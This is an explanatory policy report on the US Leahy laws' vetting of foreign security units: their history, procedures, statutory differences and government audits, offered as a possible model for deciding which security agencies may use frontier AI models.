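# Vetting security agencies unit by unit before giving them access to powerful AI

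## What does it mean to vet a security unit?

Unit vetting means checking the human rights record of a particular battalion, police squad or office before a supplier gives it training, weapons or other help. The United States has vetted foreign forces this way since the 1990s under the two Leahy laws, named after their sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy. One applies to the State Department and the other to the Defense Department, and both bar aid to a foreign security unit when officials have credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights. A similar check could in principle determine which security agencies may use frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time.

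Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit, is among the better-known cases of refusal. In *Bangladesh*, a statement to the Senate, Leahy (2017) called it the most notorious of the forces whose members had abducted people who then disappeared. He quoted the State Department's annual report, which relayed accounts of beatings, kneecappings and electric shocks by the country's security forces. Bangladeshi officials had answered his letters with denials. The United States ended its aid to the battalion in 2018. The Daily Star's *US assistance to Rab ended in 2018 for gross human rights violations* (2022) quotes the State Department spokesman Ned Price, who said the aid ended because of credible information implicating the battalion in gross violations. Price was responding to Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, who had said that the United States created and trained the force. In the same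 briefing, he defended the training that Americans were still giving to Bangladeshi security forces. The refusal applied to the battalion, and other units remained eligible unless officials had similar information about them.

By May 2025 the State Department had publicly named 113 barred units worldwide, according to Keith and Uppal's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws*, an article for the advocacy group Human Rights First.

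### Country, unit or person

A supplier that does not want to equip torturers can refuse to supply a whole country, a particular unit or an individual officer. American law provides for refusal at each level.

The oldest tool applies to whole countries. Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act, which Congress passed in 1974, forbids security assistance to any country whose government engages in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. The Congressional Research Service's *“Leahy Law” Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance* (2014) describes it as "rarely if ever invoked". In Just Security's *The “Leahy Law” Prohibiting US Assistance to Human Rights Abusers* (2017), a former State Department official who took charge of Leahy vetting in 2013 writes that the executive branch had never complied with it, and that successive administrations called it too vague and too broad.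 Cutting off a whole country is also politically hard, because it ends cooperation with every soldier and police officer there, including those with clean records.

The narrowest measures target individuals. BenarNews' *United States Sanctions Bangladesh's RAB for ‘Serious Human Rights Abuse’* (2021) reported that in December 2021 the United States put financial sanctions on the Rapid Action Battalion and six of its current and former officers, and barred a former director general, Benazir Ahmed, from entering the country. Measures against individuals are precise, but they require identifying the officer by name, and they don't affect the officer's colleagues or the unit's equipment.

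Leahy chose the unit, the level between the country and the individual. In a speech published by USIP (the United States Institute of Peace), he begins his account in Central America, where soldiers and police whom the United States had trained and equipped were committing one horrific crime after another while the country-wide provisions went unused. Stephen Rickard, a former Senate staffer and State Department official, gave the fullest explanation of the choice in testimony to a House subcommittee, which Leahy (2014), in *The Leahy Law*, put into the Congressional Record. Rickard called the law a compromise. If the government would not cut off abusive states, it could at least stop arming the units that it believed were doing the killing. Leahy also thought it unreasonable to make victims name their torturer before the government acted. Someone who has survived an interrogation may know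 only which station it took place in or what badge the men wore. A 1997 Amnesty International appeal, which the Colombia Support Network carries on its site, made the same point when it said that abusers "do not hand out business cards".

The choice also suited the law's second purpose. Besides keeping American money away from atrocities, Leahy wanted foreign governments to prosecute the people responsible. Under the State Department's law, the ban lifts once the government takes effective steps to bring them to justice. Rickard used this to answer the complaint that the law punishes whole units for the crimes of a few, since a government can restore aid to the rest of the unit by acting against the culprits. He also argued that units pass on their reputations and habits to new members, and that death squads do this as much as regiments with gallant histories. That is plausible, and it matters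 a good deal when a government claims to have replaced everyone in a unit, but he offered no evidence of how long such habits last.

The drawback of vetting only units is that, as the Just Security article points out, little in the law stops the United States from giving enormous military aid to countries with very poor human rights records, such as Egypt and the Philippines, so long as the money goes to units with nothing against them. Rickard saw this as a strength because it let Washington keep working with armies in violent places. Whether one agrees depends largely on where a country's abuses come from, since unit vetting is far better suited to abuses by a few identifiable units than to abuses that come from policy at the top.

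### When the first Leahy law dates from

The Leahy law began in 1996, though the Congressional Research Service report of 2014 and the Just Security article both give 1997. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Leahy Vetting Policy* (2021) traces the first provision to Public Law 104-208, the U.S. Congress's *Omnibus Consolidated Appropriations Act, 1997* (1996). The President signed that act on September 30, 1996, and the confusion comes from naming spending acts after the fiscal year they fund.

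The original provision covered only the State Department's account for international narcotics control, and events in Colombia soon showed how much aid it left out. According to Carlos Salinas, who worked on Latin America for Amnesty International, the organization showed a month after the provision passed that American military aid had been going to Colombian units implicated in gross violations, despite official assurances that it was not. Early in 1997 the Clinton administration chose to apply the test to all counternarcotics aid and pressed Colombia for an agreement that would let Americans check how their equipment was used. The Colombian army resisted, aid stopped, and the government did not sign until August 1. By then, members of the House of Representatives who wanted aid to reach Colombia faster had got the provision struck from the House version of the next spending bill. The Senate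 version widened it, and Congress adopted the Senate's approach. Section 570 of the U.S. Congress's *105th Congress Public Law 118*, which President Clinton signed on November 26, 1997, extended the ban to all the funds in the annual foreign aid act.

Congress added a Defense Department version for fiscal year 1999, which at first covered only training. It made the State Department's law permanent in 2008 and extended the Defense Department's law to equipment and other assistance in January 2014. The two laws are similar, but only the Secretary of Defense may waive the ban, and only in extraordinary circumstances.

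### What the terms mean in practice

Much of the law's effect depends on how officials interpret a few words in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) sets out the usual interpretations.

A **security force** is any organization that a state authorizes to use force, including by searching, detaining or arresting people. Armies and police forces are the standard examples, and the Rapid Action Battalion also qualifies. Civilians are a harder case. The State Department vets uniformed military and police but not civilian security officials, according to the Just Security article, while the Defense Department has routinely submitted civilian defense ministry staff for vetting as a matter of policy. A civilian eavesdropping agency with no power of arrest could fall outside the definition, and that gap matters much more when supplying software than when supplying rifles.

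The **unit** is the body whose record officials check, and its size can vary widely. It can be a single police station, and Keith and Uppal found many local stations in Central America and the Caribbean on the public lists. For armies, State Department guidance recommends vetting at the level of the battalion or below. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2024) on the training of Ukrainian forces, a squad has 4 to 10 soldiers, a company up to 200, a battalion up to 1,000 and a brigade up to 5,000. The level matters because a search under a brigade's name can miss a report that mentions only one of its battalions. If soldiers on loan to a joint task force torture a prisoner, officials have to decide whether the abuse counts against only the task force or also against the regiments that lent them. The Just Security article presents this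 as an open question.

Section 502B defines a **gross violation of human rights** broadly, including cruel treatment and prolonged detention without trial. In practice, vetting officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, rape under color of law (rape by someone using an official position) and enforced disappearance, such as when police abduct an opposition activist and then deny holding him. They generally do not count civilian deaths in combat, even when credible outsiders think soldiers broke the laws of war. They may refuse aid over corruption or other misconduct, but the Leahy laws do not require them to.

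Surveillance is missing from that list. An office that reads a city's private messages and passes on the names of government critics has not itself tortured or killed anyone. The former official writes in Just Security that the department restricts those who committed or ordered a violation, but not those who knew of it and did nothing. Vetting the whole unit catches some of those who knew, but an office that only supplies the names might well pass.

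The standard of proof is **credible information**, and it is meant to be low. Until 2011 the State Department's law required credible "evidence". Congress changed the word to "information" so that nobody would expect material fit for an American court. Later spending acts specified that the information need only support a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, and that officials may not dismiss it solely because its source has criticized American policy. For example, consistent testimony from relatives that the men who took a prisoner introduced themselves as members of a particular unit can qualify. The former official still found the bar "surprisingly hard to meet", because departments that wanted to train somebody could usually find a fault in the report or in whoever had made it.

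The Leahy laws apply only to "assistance", which the executive branch takes to mean help paid for with American public money. A government is therefore subject to vetting if it buys American weapons with an American grant, but not if it uses its own money. NNSA, whose budget comes from neither of the funding streams the laws cover, concluded in 2015 that its own assistance was exempt. As officials now read them, the laws would also not cover an agency that pays for its own AI subscription. Both laws concern only foreign forces, so they do not apply to American police or soldiers.

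### How an agency gets a frontier model

A frontier model is stored as files of weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds. What a supplier can know about a user, and whether it can stop that user, depends largely on who holds those files. A security agency can get access in four ways.

Hosted access is the simplest of the four and leaves the supplier with the most control. The agency sends its requests over a network to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The supplier can keep logs, tie them to an account and close the account.

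Agencies that handle secrets may instead want a copy of the model on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. The developer or a cloud partner installs it there. That company knows which ministry signed the contract, but its staff may be unable to read the requests or tell which office is sending them. Withholding the next version may be easier than withdrawing the one already installed.

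A third way is through a contractor's product. For example, a police force buys a program for searching case files, and the program sends text to another company's model. The model's developer sells to the contractor and may never learn that a particular station is using the model.

Finally, the agency can download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published for anyone to run. The agency doesn't have to buy anything or open an account. The developer can attach conditions to the license, but it cannot see whether a user breaks them or cut off the user's access.

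The buyer's record matters because a capable model could do much of the work of repression. Large-scale repression has always needed many people to listen to calls, read letters and keep files. A capable model can read and summarize messages in most major languages, at a volume no team of clerks could manage, and pick out the people who fit a description. Leahy's 2017 statement quotes claims by Bangladeshi opposition members that security forces were singling out activists in their parties, and a force that does this could use a model to find more of them, faster. A military unit could have a model rank people or buildings as targets, leaving officers to approve a list they have little time to check. A model that is good at programming can also look for flaws in phones and computers and write the code to break into them. Each of these uses can be legitimate. Police trace kidnappers through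 their messages, and armies have to choose targets. But two units in the same country could use the same model very differently, so the buyer's country is a poor guide to how the model will be used.

That reasoning led Leahy to focus on units rather than whole countries. A government or an AI developer might be able to do the same with AI models by checking the record of the battalion, station or office that will use them, and refusing access to those that have committed grave abuses.

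## How does Leahy vetting work, step by step?

Suppose an American embassy wants to send a police lieutenant to a course on investigating kidnappings, paid for by the State Department. Before the lieutenant can go, officials at the embassy and in Washington have to check the records of both the lieutenant and the lieutenant's unit. The State Department runs these checks for both Leahy laws, so a soldier the Defense Department wants to train goes through the same steps.

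The State Department instructs its staff on vetting in a guide, *Compliance with the State and DOD Leahy Laws*, which it issued in 2007 and updated in 2012. Two later studies describe how officials apply these instructions. *Human Rights* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, draws on visits to eight embassies. *Improving Implementation of the Department of Defense Leahy Law* (McNerney, Blank and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with more than 75 officials. The Defense Department sponsored that study, which was done at RAND, a research organization.

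### From nomination to decision

The embassy office that wants to provide the help starts the request. For a soldier, that is usually the office that handles the Defense Department's dealings with the host country's military. The office asks the host government for the nominee's name, rank, position, unit, and date and place of birth. Mistakes are common, and officials at one embassy estimated that about a quarter of the information they received needed further investigation. Besides soldiers and police, embassies vet prison guards, armed game wardens, coast guards, and customs, border and tax enforcement officers.

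Embassy staff enter the nominees in INVEST (International Vetting and Security Tracking), the online database that replaced an exchange of diplomatic cables in 2010. They group everyone bound for the same course into a "batch". INVEST also stores past vetting results, which the department requires embassies to search. Officials complained to McNerney and colleagues that it was "clunky" and "just a gigantic spreadsheet", though the researchers thought it had made a variable and opaque process more uniform. INVEST doesn't record whether a course went ahead, so nobody can use it to count how much training the vetting has stopped.

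The embassy must vet the lieutenant's unit as well as the lieutenant. Congress imposed this rule on training in 2011 and extended it in 2014 to individuals who receive equipment or other help. According to the 2014 Congressional Research Service report, embassies had sometimes treated a single trainee as a "unit" of one. This meant an officer with a clean record could get training even if others in the same battalion had been torturing prisoners.

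In Leahy vetting, the unit is the lowest body "capable of exercising command and discipline over its members". In the lieutenant's case, that might be a single station. If all the trainees in a group come from one unit, and the unit and its commander have both passed vetting, department guidance doesn't require a check on each member. The embassy in Bogotá was checking every member anyway because of the Colombian forces' history.

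The embassy then checks consular, political, security and human rights records. Consular staff search the visa screening system. Security officers and any American law enforcement agencies with staff at the embassy search their own files. The guide also recommends asking local human rights groups, journalists and host government officials, and searching under several spellings of a name. Each embassy decides which of its offices take part and writes its own procedures.

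If a search turns up an accusation, the embassy has to decide whether it is credible. Under the guide, major international human rights groups and most independent newspapers count as relatively credible, while the credibility of smaller groups and opposition parties varies. Officials prefer a second source but can act without one.

They also need evidence that ties the abuse to the unit. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over this requirement in Colombia. In 2010 the Fellowship of Reconciliation, an advocacy group, alleged that American aid had gone to vetted brigades and battalions in areas with many reports of soldiers murdering poor civilians and passing them off as dead guerrillas. The group assumed that a unit operating where a murder took place had probably committed it. American officials replied that location alone was not enough, because several units might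 have been in the area at the time. Their objection is reasonable, but requiring more than location makes it hard to bar a unit whose victims never learn its name.

The embassy can then approve the lieutenant, reject or suspend the request, or ask Washington for guidance. It removes rejected and suspended nominees from the batch and sends the rest to the State Department. Vetting ends at the embassy only for "Fast Track" countries, which the department considers functioning democracies without a record of human rights abuse. In 2014 these included Poland, Chile and Mongolia.

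In Washington, two bureaus review the lieutenant's case separately. The Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor oversees vetting, and the regional bureau handles relations with the lieutenant's country. In slides from 2014, the U.S. Army told planners to allow at least ten working days for this stage. If neither bureau finds anything, the lieutenant is approved.

If officials find an accusation and can't settle whether it is credible, the human rights bureau calls in a wider group from the State Department, which may send questions back to the embassy. The aid stays on hold until the group reaches consensus, so officials who remain unconvinced can keep the lieutenant off the course by not agreeing. Defense Department officials have less influence, even though many of the nominees are theirs. Many of these officials told McNerney and colleagues that they had little voice in the discussions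 and often didn't learn why a case had failed. One interviewee alleged that the State Department had intentionally "let the clock run out" on a contentious case.

A case can end in approval, rejection, suspension or cancellation. Almost nine in ten cases between 2011 and 2015 ended in approval, which lasts one year. Rejection formally bars the nominee from the aid. Suspension means officials found a possible problem but could not agree on whether it was credible or serious enough for rejection. A suspended nominee gets no aid, but the department does not add suspended units to its public list of barred units. Cancellation, which the department introduced in 2014, is for paperwork problems, such as a missing date of birth that nobody supplied in time.

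Suspensions fell sharply once officials could cancel cases instead, which suggests that most earlier suspensions were for clerical reasons. But McNerney and colleagues heard that some officials might be cancelling borderline cases to avoid the stigma of a suspension. If so, some suspected abuse is recorded as a paperwork problem.

Officials may also turn down a nominee over lesser matters, such as an arrest for drunk driving or domestic violence.

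### The two statutes compared

The State Department's Leahy law is section 2378d of title 22 of the U.S. Code, and the Defense Department's is section 362 of title 10. Officials use the same procedure for both, but the laws differ in what happens after officials find credible information.

| | State Department law (22 U.S.C. 2378d) | Defense Department law (10 U.S.C. 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act or the Arms Export Control Act to a unit if the Secretary of State has credible information that it committed a gross violation of human rights | No Defense Department money for training, equipment or other assistance to a unit if the Secretary of Defense has such information |
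| Exception | The Secretary of State determines, and reports to Congress, that the government "is taking effective steps" to bring those responsible to justice | The Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Secretary of State, determines that the government "has taken all necessary corrective steps", or that the aid is needed for disaster relief or another humanitarian or national security emergency |
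| Waiver | None | The Secretary of Defense may waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" after consulting the Secretary of State |
| Duty to inform the foreign government | Since 2022, a regular list of barred units, where the recipient units are not known in advance | None |
| Publication | The names of barred units, unless the Secretary of State justifies secrecy to Congress | None |

The Defense Department has to report to Congress within 15 days of using an exception or waiver. For a waiver, it must describe the violation, the circumstances that justified the waiver and the foreign unit involved.

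According to GAO, State Department guidance on "effective steps" to bring offenders to justice requires the foreign government to carry out a credible investigation and see that those credibly accused face impartial prosecution or appropriate discipline. Transferring the offenders to another unit or merely opening an investigation doesn't count. The government need not have finished these steps, since the statute requires only that it "is taking" them.

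"All necessary corrective steps" sounds stricter because the government must already have taken every such step, but the phrase does not mention justice. The Defense Department told GAO that suitable steps depended on the facts and could include removing the violator from the unit or training the unit in human rights and the law of war. A government could conceivably do both without punishing anyone.

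In 2013 the difference still mattered little in practice. State Department officials knew of no case in which the Secretary of State had used the exception, and the Defense Department had never used its own exception or waiver. In February 2015 the two departments adopted a joint policy to bring their standards closer together.

### How a barred unit regains aid

A barred unit can become eligible again through a process officials call remediation. At a USIP event, Tom Malinowski, then the State Department's top human rights official, called remediation fundamental to the law's original intent of demanding accountability and keeping the United States from being complicit in abuses.

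McNerney and colleagues reported that Mexico, Afghanistan, Georgia and Guyana had regained aid for barred units through remediation. In the successful cases, senior officials had made a long-term commitment, and embassy staff had consulted repeatedly with both departments in Washington. Attempts elsewhere were rare, and an embassy official described the process as "near impossible". One regional military command asked embassies in 2013 to suggest units for remediation and had received no reply by 2016. The researchers examined written procedures from 16 embassies, and only one embassy's covered remediation.

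Old crimes are particularly difficult. Interviewees complained that a unit could stay barred for a violation more than ten years old even if everyone in it had since left. They wanted new guidance because the ban kept the United States from working with valuable partners. But clearing a unit because time has passed would reward a government that simply waited for its offenders to retire. And if Rickard is right that units pass on their habits, even a complete change of personnel may not be enough.

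Colombia offers evidence over a longer period, but about its whole military rather than one unit's remediation. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2014 that few Colombian military units could pass vetting in the early years but that many had since become eligible. The State Department said vetting had clearly contributed to the military's better record, and staff who did the vetting said it had made the Colombian authorities more accountable. Most of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the program, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation's charges about aid given in 2005 and 2006 cast doubt on it.

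### The seven procedures Congress added in 2011

Before December 2011, the State Department's law banned aid to abusive units but said little about how officials were supposed to find them. Congress then required the department to set up seven procedures. GAO checked on each of them in 2013:

1. Keep a current list, for every country, of all the units that receive American help. The department ordered embassies to submit their lists, and 97 percent had done so by July 2013.
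2. Make it easier for people outside the government to report abuses. The department planned to open a web portal by the end of 2013.
3. Regularly request information from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other parts of the government. The vetting guide met this requirement by including searches of databases that draw on those sources.
4. Evaluate the information and preserve it. The guide covered how to weigh an accusation and told officials to upload their findings to INVEST.
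5. Vet the individual's unit along with the individual. The department gave embassies 30 days in the spring of 2012 to adopt the rule.
6. Try to identify the unit when there is credible information about a violation but no name for the perpetrators' unit. Officials could use the embassy's resources to investigate, and the department promised more guidance.
7. Publish the names of barred units "to the maximum extent practicable". This was the only procedure for which the department had not yet issued any guidance.

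The web portal, called the Human Rights Reporting Gateway, did not open until 2022. An article in Just Security describes years of internal opposition before then and reports that many local organizations have never heard of the portal. That limits the sixth procedure too, because the people most likely to know which unit took a prisoner are often the prisoner's relatives and neighbors. The 2014 Congressional Research Service report also noted a warning that people who wanted to discredit a unit could send false reports through an anonymous system.

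Congress tightened the publication rule in 2022. The Secretary of State must now publish a barred unit's name unless disclosure would be against the national security interest, and must give congressional committees a detailed justification, which may be classified, for each name withheld. No such rule applies to the Defense Department, whose results Keith and Uppal call "even more opaque".

### When the recipient is not known in advance

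The lieutenant's request is easy to vet in one respect, because the embassy knows who will take the course. But if the United States pays for a shipment of artillery shells, they could go into the recipient's national stocks, and its army could decide months later which battalions get them. Officials call this **non-traceable assistance** because there is no particular unit to check before delivery.

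Congress addressed the problem in spending acts for 2020 and 2021 and amended the State Department's law in 2022. Since December 31, 2022, a recipient government has had to agree in writing, as a condition of aid, not to pass it to barred units. The Secretary of State must regularly give the government a list of those units. According to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025), the State Department has signed such agreements with Egypt, Israel, Jordan and Ukraine, and it reviews allegations for those countries in working groups called Leahy vetting forums.

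Here officials supply the whole country and name the excluded units, whereas in an ordinary case they approve a unit before it receives anything. They also depend on the recipient government to keep its promise. As GAO notes, the Leahy laws do not require anyone to monitor equipment after its transfer, and the monitoring that American officials do under other laws mostly concerns where weapons are and how securely the recipient stores them.

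Until 2022, whenever officials withheld money from any unit, the Secretary of State had to promptly tell the foreign government the basis for the decision and, where practicable, help it bring the offenders to justice. The amendment replaced that requirement with the rule on lists. An embassy can still explain why it rejected the lieutenant, but this statute no longer requires it to. That makes the law less useful for accountability, because a government can't investigate an accusation it doesn't know about. In 2013, officials in four of the eight countries that GAO visited said they would like to know about credible accusations against their forces so that they could investigate them.

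### What the laws leave out

The biggest gap in Leahy vetting is arms sales, because officials interpret "assistance" as help funded by the American government. A government that spends its own money can buy weapons without vetting, either from the American government through its Foreign Military Sales program or directly from an American company.

This reading is debatable because the ban covers assistance "under this Act or the Arms Export Control Act", and the latter is the main law on weapons sales. A former vetting official raises this point in Just Security. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service still listed Foreign Military Sales among the programs subject to the law, but its 2025 brief says that officials do not apply the law to them. On the other hand, a sale at full price is not assistance in the everyday sense, and Congress has amended the law several times without saying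 that it covers sales.

Transfers of American weapons and military services, including grants, reached $80 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. Human rights are one of the criteria officials use to review proposed sales, but an abusive unit in the buyer's army does not automatically stop a sale. State Department officials told GAO that when they found damaging information, they preferred to work with the buyer to change the request rather than deny it.

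The Leahy law's application to some Defense Department programs is also disputed. Section 333 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign security forces*, 2017) expressly applies the law to the department's main program for training and equipping foreign forces. Congress has been less clear about two other programs, one under section 127e of the same title, which supports counterterrorism operations, and one known as Section 1202, which supports irregular warfare. In the defense act for fiscal year 2021, it added some human rights requirements to both without specifying that the Leahy law applied.

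The Defense Department's 2014 guidance exempts several more programs on the grounds that they benefit the United States at least as much as the partner, which makes them cooperation rather than aid. But a unit's human rights record has no bearing on which side benefits more, so an abusive unit could qualify as easily as any other.

Money from other parts of the government can fall outside both Leahy laws. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives the example of park rangers who receive conservation funding from the Fish and Wildlife Service. Congress can also exempt a program by letting officials spend its money "notwithstanding" other laws. In 2014 such clauses covered the State Department's funds for fighting drugs and crime, as well as its antiterrorism and demining programs, but the department generally vetted recipients anyway as a matter of policy. A later administration could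 drop that policy without asking Congress.

Congress has passed separate provisions against aid to units that commit sexual exploitation or abuse, or that use excessive force against peaceful protesters. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how officials apply these provisions and whether they check for such conduct during Leahy vetting.

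## What did government auditors find?

Auditors from GAO and from each department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) have examined how officials vet foreign units and monitor what those units receive. An OIG is an internal watchdog that reports independently of the department's managers. Since 2011 the auditors have found three main kinds of weakness: gaps in paperwork, such as embassies with no written vetting procedures; officials who often didn't know which unit would get the equipment; and accusations that nobody pursued. As far as the public versions of the audits show, none of the auditors checked whether units that passed vetting should have failed. The audits are therefore much better evidence of how officials run the system than of how many abusive units it misses.

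### Equipment for the Persian Gulf

GAO's *Southeast Asia* (2005), which covered about $265.7 million in aid to forces in the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia, called for better human rights reviews. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (2011) found that the State Department vetted the people it trained in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not the units it equipped there.

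In the nine months after INVEST came into use in the region, officials vetted 766 individuals and 12 units for training. They did not similarly vet the recipients of more than $188 million in American-funded equipment for Bahrain and Oman, including helicopters, missile systems and small arms. Bahrain's security forces were suppressing demonstrations that year.

When officials allocated the money, they signed a memo stating that they knew of no credible evidence against any unit that might benefit, instead of vetting each unit. But these memos typically named a recipient as large as an interior ministry. The department said it often learned which unit would get the equipment only months or years later, and it had no procedure for checking the unit at that point. A company that sells an AI model to an interior ministry would have the same problem.

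The auditors also looked at end-use monitoring, the checks officials make after delivery. The Defense Department's program, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the government itself sells or gives, while the State Department's, Blue Lantern, covers exports by American companies. In early 2011, Defense Department officials spent five weeks visiting 29 sites to check the serial numbers of more than 4,000 night vision devices that the Saudi National Guard held and that Saudi Arabia had bought in the early 1990s. The State Department had licensed companies to export more than 11,000 newer devices to the Saudi defense ministry, but it did not systematically track their serial numbers. The auditors reviewed 13 Blue Lantern checks on deliveries, and in 10 of them nobody had visited the user.

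The State Department agreed to GAO's recommendation that it start vetting the units that received equipment, but GAO closed the recommendation in August 2016 as not implemented. The department had rejected another recommendation, that embassy staff visit the user whenever they check a delivery, saying visits were not always necessary or feasible. The two departments carried out the remaining recommendations, including one to make their monitoring of night vision devices more alike.

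In September 2011, GAO also reviewed vetting for counterinsurgency aid to Pakistan, but that report is restricted and not public. *Accountability for U.S. Equipment Provided to Pakistani Security Forces*, a public GAO report from the same year, examined how officials tracked equipment and found that the Defense Department's written procedures for its Islamabad warehouse were incomplete.

### Written procedures at eight embassies

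The 2013 audit was mostly about documentation. The State Department had told embassies since at least 2003 to put their vetting procedures in writing. When GAO asked in July 2013, the department's human rights bureau had reviewed procedures from only 43 of the 159 embassies that had vetted anyone in fiscal year 2012. The bureau could not readily tell whether the other 116 had any procedures.

Auditors visited eight embassies, in Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras, Thailand, Malaysia, Bangladesh, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They chose countries of human rights concern that received several kinds of aid, so the results don't represent embassies in general. Two of the eight wrote their first procedures during the audit. Staff at three others said they had updated theirs because the auditors were coming, and the embassy in Kinshasa had a document describing a process it no longer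 followed.

Staff at six of the eight embassies wanted clearer guidance on the department's duty to inform a foreign government about withheld aid and help it bring the offenders to justice. One official didn't know whether to offer that help to senior or mid-level officials in the host government. The embassies also differed on when the duty applied. Five had procedures for informing the government of both rejections and suspensions, and one covered only rejections. Only three of the eight mentioned helping with prosecutions. The auditors did not check whether the embassies had informed anyone.

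Both online courses for vetting staff left out the changes Congress had made in 2011, including the rule on vetting a trainee's unit. Of the staff the auditors asked, 12 of the 15 in Washington and six of the eight embassy coordinators had taken these courses.

The department accepted all three recommendations but proposed a different way to carry out the one on written procedures. It told GAO that it would stop requiring the human rights bureau to review the procedures and would instead monitor embassies' activity in INVEST, which it considered more effective. The auditors objected that INVEST doesn't store the procedures, so monitoring it could not show whether an embassy had any.

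GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as implemented. The department issued guidance on informing governments in June 2014. By April 2017 it had reviewed procedures from 123 embassies and asked another 38 for theirs, many of them in countries such as Denmark and Ireland where it had no significant human rights concerns. It updated the course for embassy staff in January 2014 but decided not to update the one for staff in Washington, because planned changes to INVEST would make that course obsolete. GAO can therefore record a recommendation as implemented when a department has done most, but not all, of what the auditors asked.

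### Egyptian trainees

Of these audits, GAO's *Security Assistance* (2016) came closest to testing the results of vetting. It covered Egypt, to which the United States allocated about $6.5 billion in security aid between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. Auditors drew a random sample of 166 names from lists of Egyptians who had taken American-funded courses, looked for each name in INVEST, and concluded that some had received training without the required vetting. The State Department deemed their estimate of the percentage sensitive, so it isn't in the public version. The department also couldn't produce a list of trainees for one of its accounts, so the auditors couldn't test that account.

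A sample like this shows whether officials ran the check, but not whether the result was right, because the auditors did not investigate the records of the people who passed.

Between October 2010 and March 2015, officials vetted 5,581 Egyptian individuals and units, approving 5,004 and rejecting 18. They rejected nobody after July 2013, when President Mohamed Morsi was removed from power, although department memos noted that violent incidents that July and August were still under review. Department officials told GAO that rejections were rare partly because the embassy screened out problem candidates before submitting any names. That may well be true, but the vetting figures leave out names that were never submitted, so the low number is equally consistent with careful screening and careless vetting.

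In one case, the process worked as intended. Officials suspended a nominee in fiscal year 2015 because they couldn't rule out that his unit had taken part in torture at a military prison. The embassy later supplied information that cleared the unit, and officials approved him for a different course the same year.

The embassy had also recorded little about Egyptian abuses in INVEST since the start of fiscal year 2011, although department rules required it to. Officials search INVEST when they vet someone, so they may miss abuses that were never entered.

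Officials used the same kind of memo for equipment going to Egypt as they had for the Gulf. The auditors read all eight memos covering Egypt's military grants over the five years. In each, the department stated that it knew of no credible information against any unit that would benefit, but officials acknowledged that these statements were not based on any required process. None of the memos specified which units could receive the equipment. Two memos named forces that would not receive it, and one of those memos, covering about $584 million, excluded the Cairo military police.

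Checks after delivery depended on Egypt's cooperation. Egypt had agreed in writing to inspections, but in 2012 and 2014 its officials refused to let American inspectors into a storage site for night vision devices. Only four of the 12 Blue Lantern checks in Egypt over five years got a complete answer. In one check, the Egyptian government did not answer when asked what had happened to cartridges and smoke grenades sold to the interior ministry, or how the ministry had used them, and the State Department closed the check as favorable.

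GAO made six recommendations and has closed all six as implemented. The embassy now keeps lists of trainees and records alleged abuses in INVEST. The department's 2017 vetting guide requires officials to screen equipment transfers and confirms that in some circumstances they may approve a smaller unit within a larger one that is barred. A new version of INVEST with more features for vetting equipment came out in October 2019, eight years after the Gulf audit. The department never found out why the Egyptian records were missing, and told GAO in 2017 that many of the cases were too old to reconstruct.

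### An understaffed human rights bureau

The State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor* (2018) examined the Washington office that runs vetting, drawing on more than 300 interviews and a survey of embassies. Of the 83 embassies that answered a question about the office's support, 68 said it was effective. But the number of cases had risen by 42 percent between 2011 and 2017, while the number of people assigned to vetting in the office had fallen from 12 to nine since July 2016.

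The department told GAO in 2013 that it would ensure compliance by monitoring INVEST. Five years later, inspectors found that the office had no process for tracking whether embassies complied and no way to check whether vetting staff in Washington had run the required searches. During the inspection, office staff identified up to 23,000 INVEST records that were duplicates or had never been closed. The database was also missing some Defense Department cases from Afghanistan.

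The most important finding concerned the 4,842 cases that officials suspended between 2015 and 2017 because of information about gross violations of human rights. They rejected 357 cases in the same period. Staff told the inspectors that they had too few people to investigate all the suspended cases. The shortage left some innocent units without aid and kept possibly guilty units off the list of barred units, though it did not by itself let abusers through, because suspended nominees get no aid. Embassies also did not have to tell a government why they had suspended one of its units.

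Staff gave the same reason for delays in remediation. By May 2018 the department had restored eligibility in 12 cases.

The inspectors made ten recommendations about the bureau. Two asked the vetting office to write internal control procedures and monitor compliance with them, and to measure its workload to work out how many staff it needed. The department agreed to all ten, and the State Department OIG classified them as resolved, its term for recommendations where the two sides have agreed on a remedy, even if the work is not yet done.

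### Where the weapons are and how they are used

Vetting covers a unit's conduct before it receives aid. American monitoring programs are not set up to determine whether the unit then commits abuses with that aid.

The Arms Export Control Act requires the government to monitor the weapons it provides so that it has reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients use them for the intended purposes. But officials from the Defense and State departments told GAO, for its April 2025 report, that their monitoring programs, Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern, were not meant to track how recipients use weapons. Inspectors count the items, look at the locks and fences, and check that nobody has passed anything on. State Department officials added that using a weapon in a way that harms civilians would not necessarily be misuse, and the act doesn't mention human rights.

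GAO learned that neither the Defense Department nor the State Department had investigated any allegation that forces in Honduras or El Salvador misused equipment from the Defense Department between 2017 and 2021. Some reports alleged that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American rifles. A later armory inspection could have accounted for every rifle without detecting such misuse. In November 2022, GAO recommended that the Defense Department evaluate whether its Golden Sentry program gave reasonable assurance that equipment was used as intended. The department agreed, and in 2025 it was still working on the review with the State Department.

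A company hosting an AI model would be able to tell from its logs who had the model and how they used it, but if an agency kept a copy on a closed network, the company might be able to confirm only that the agency still had it.

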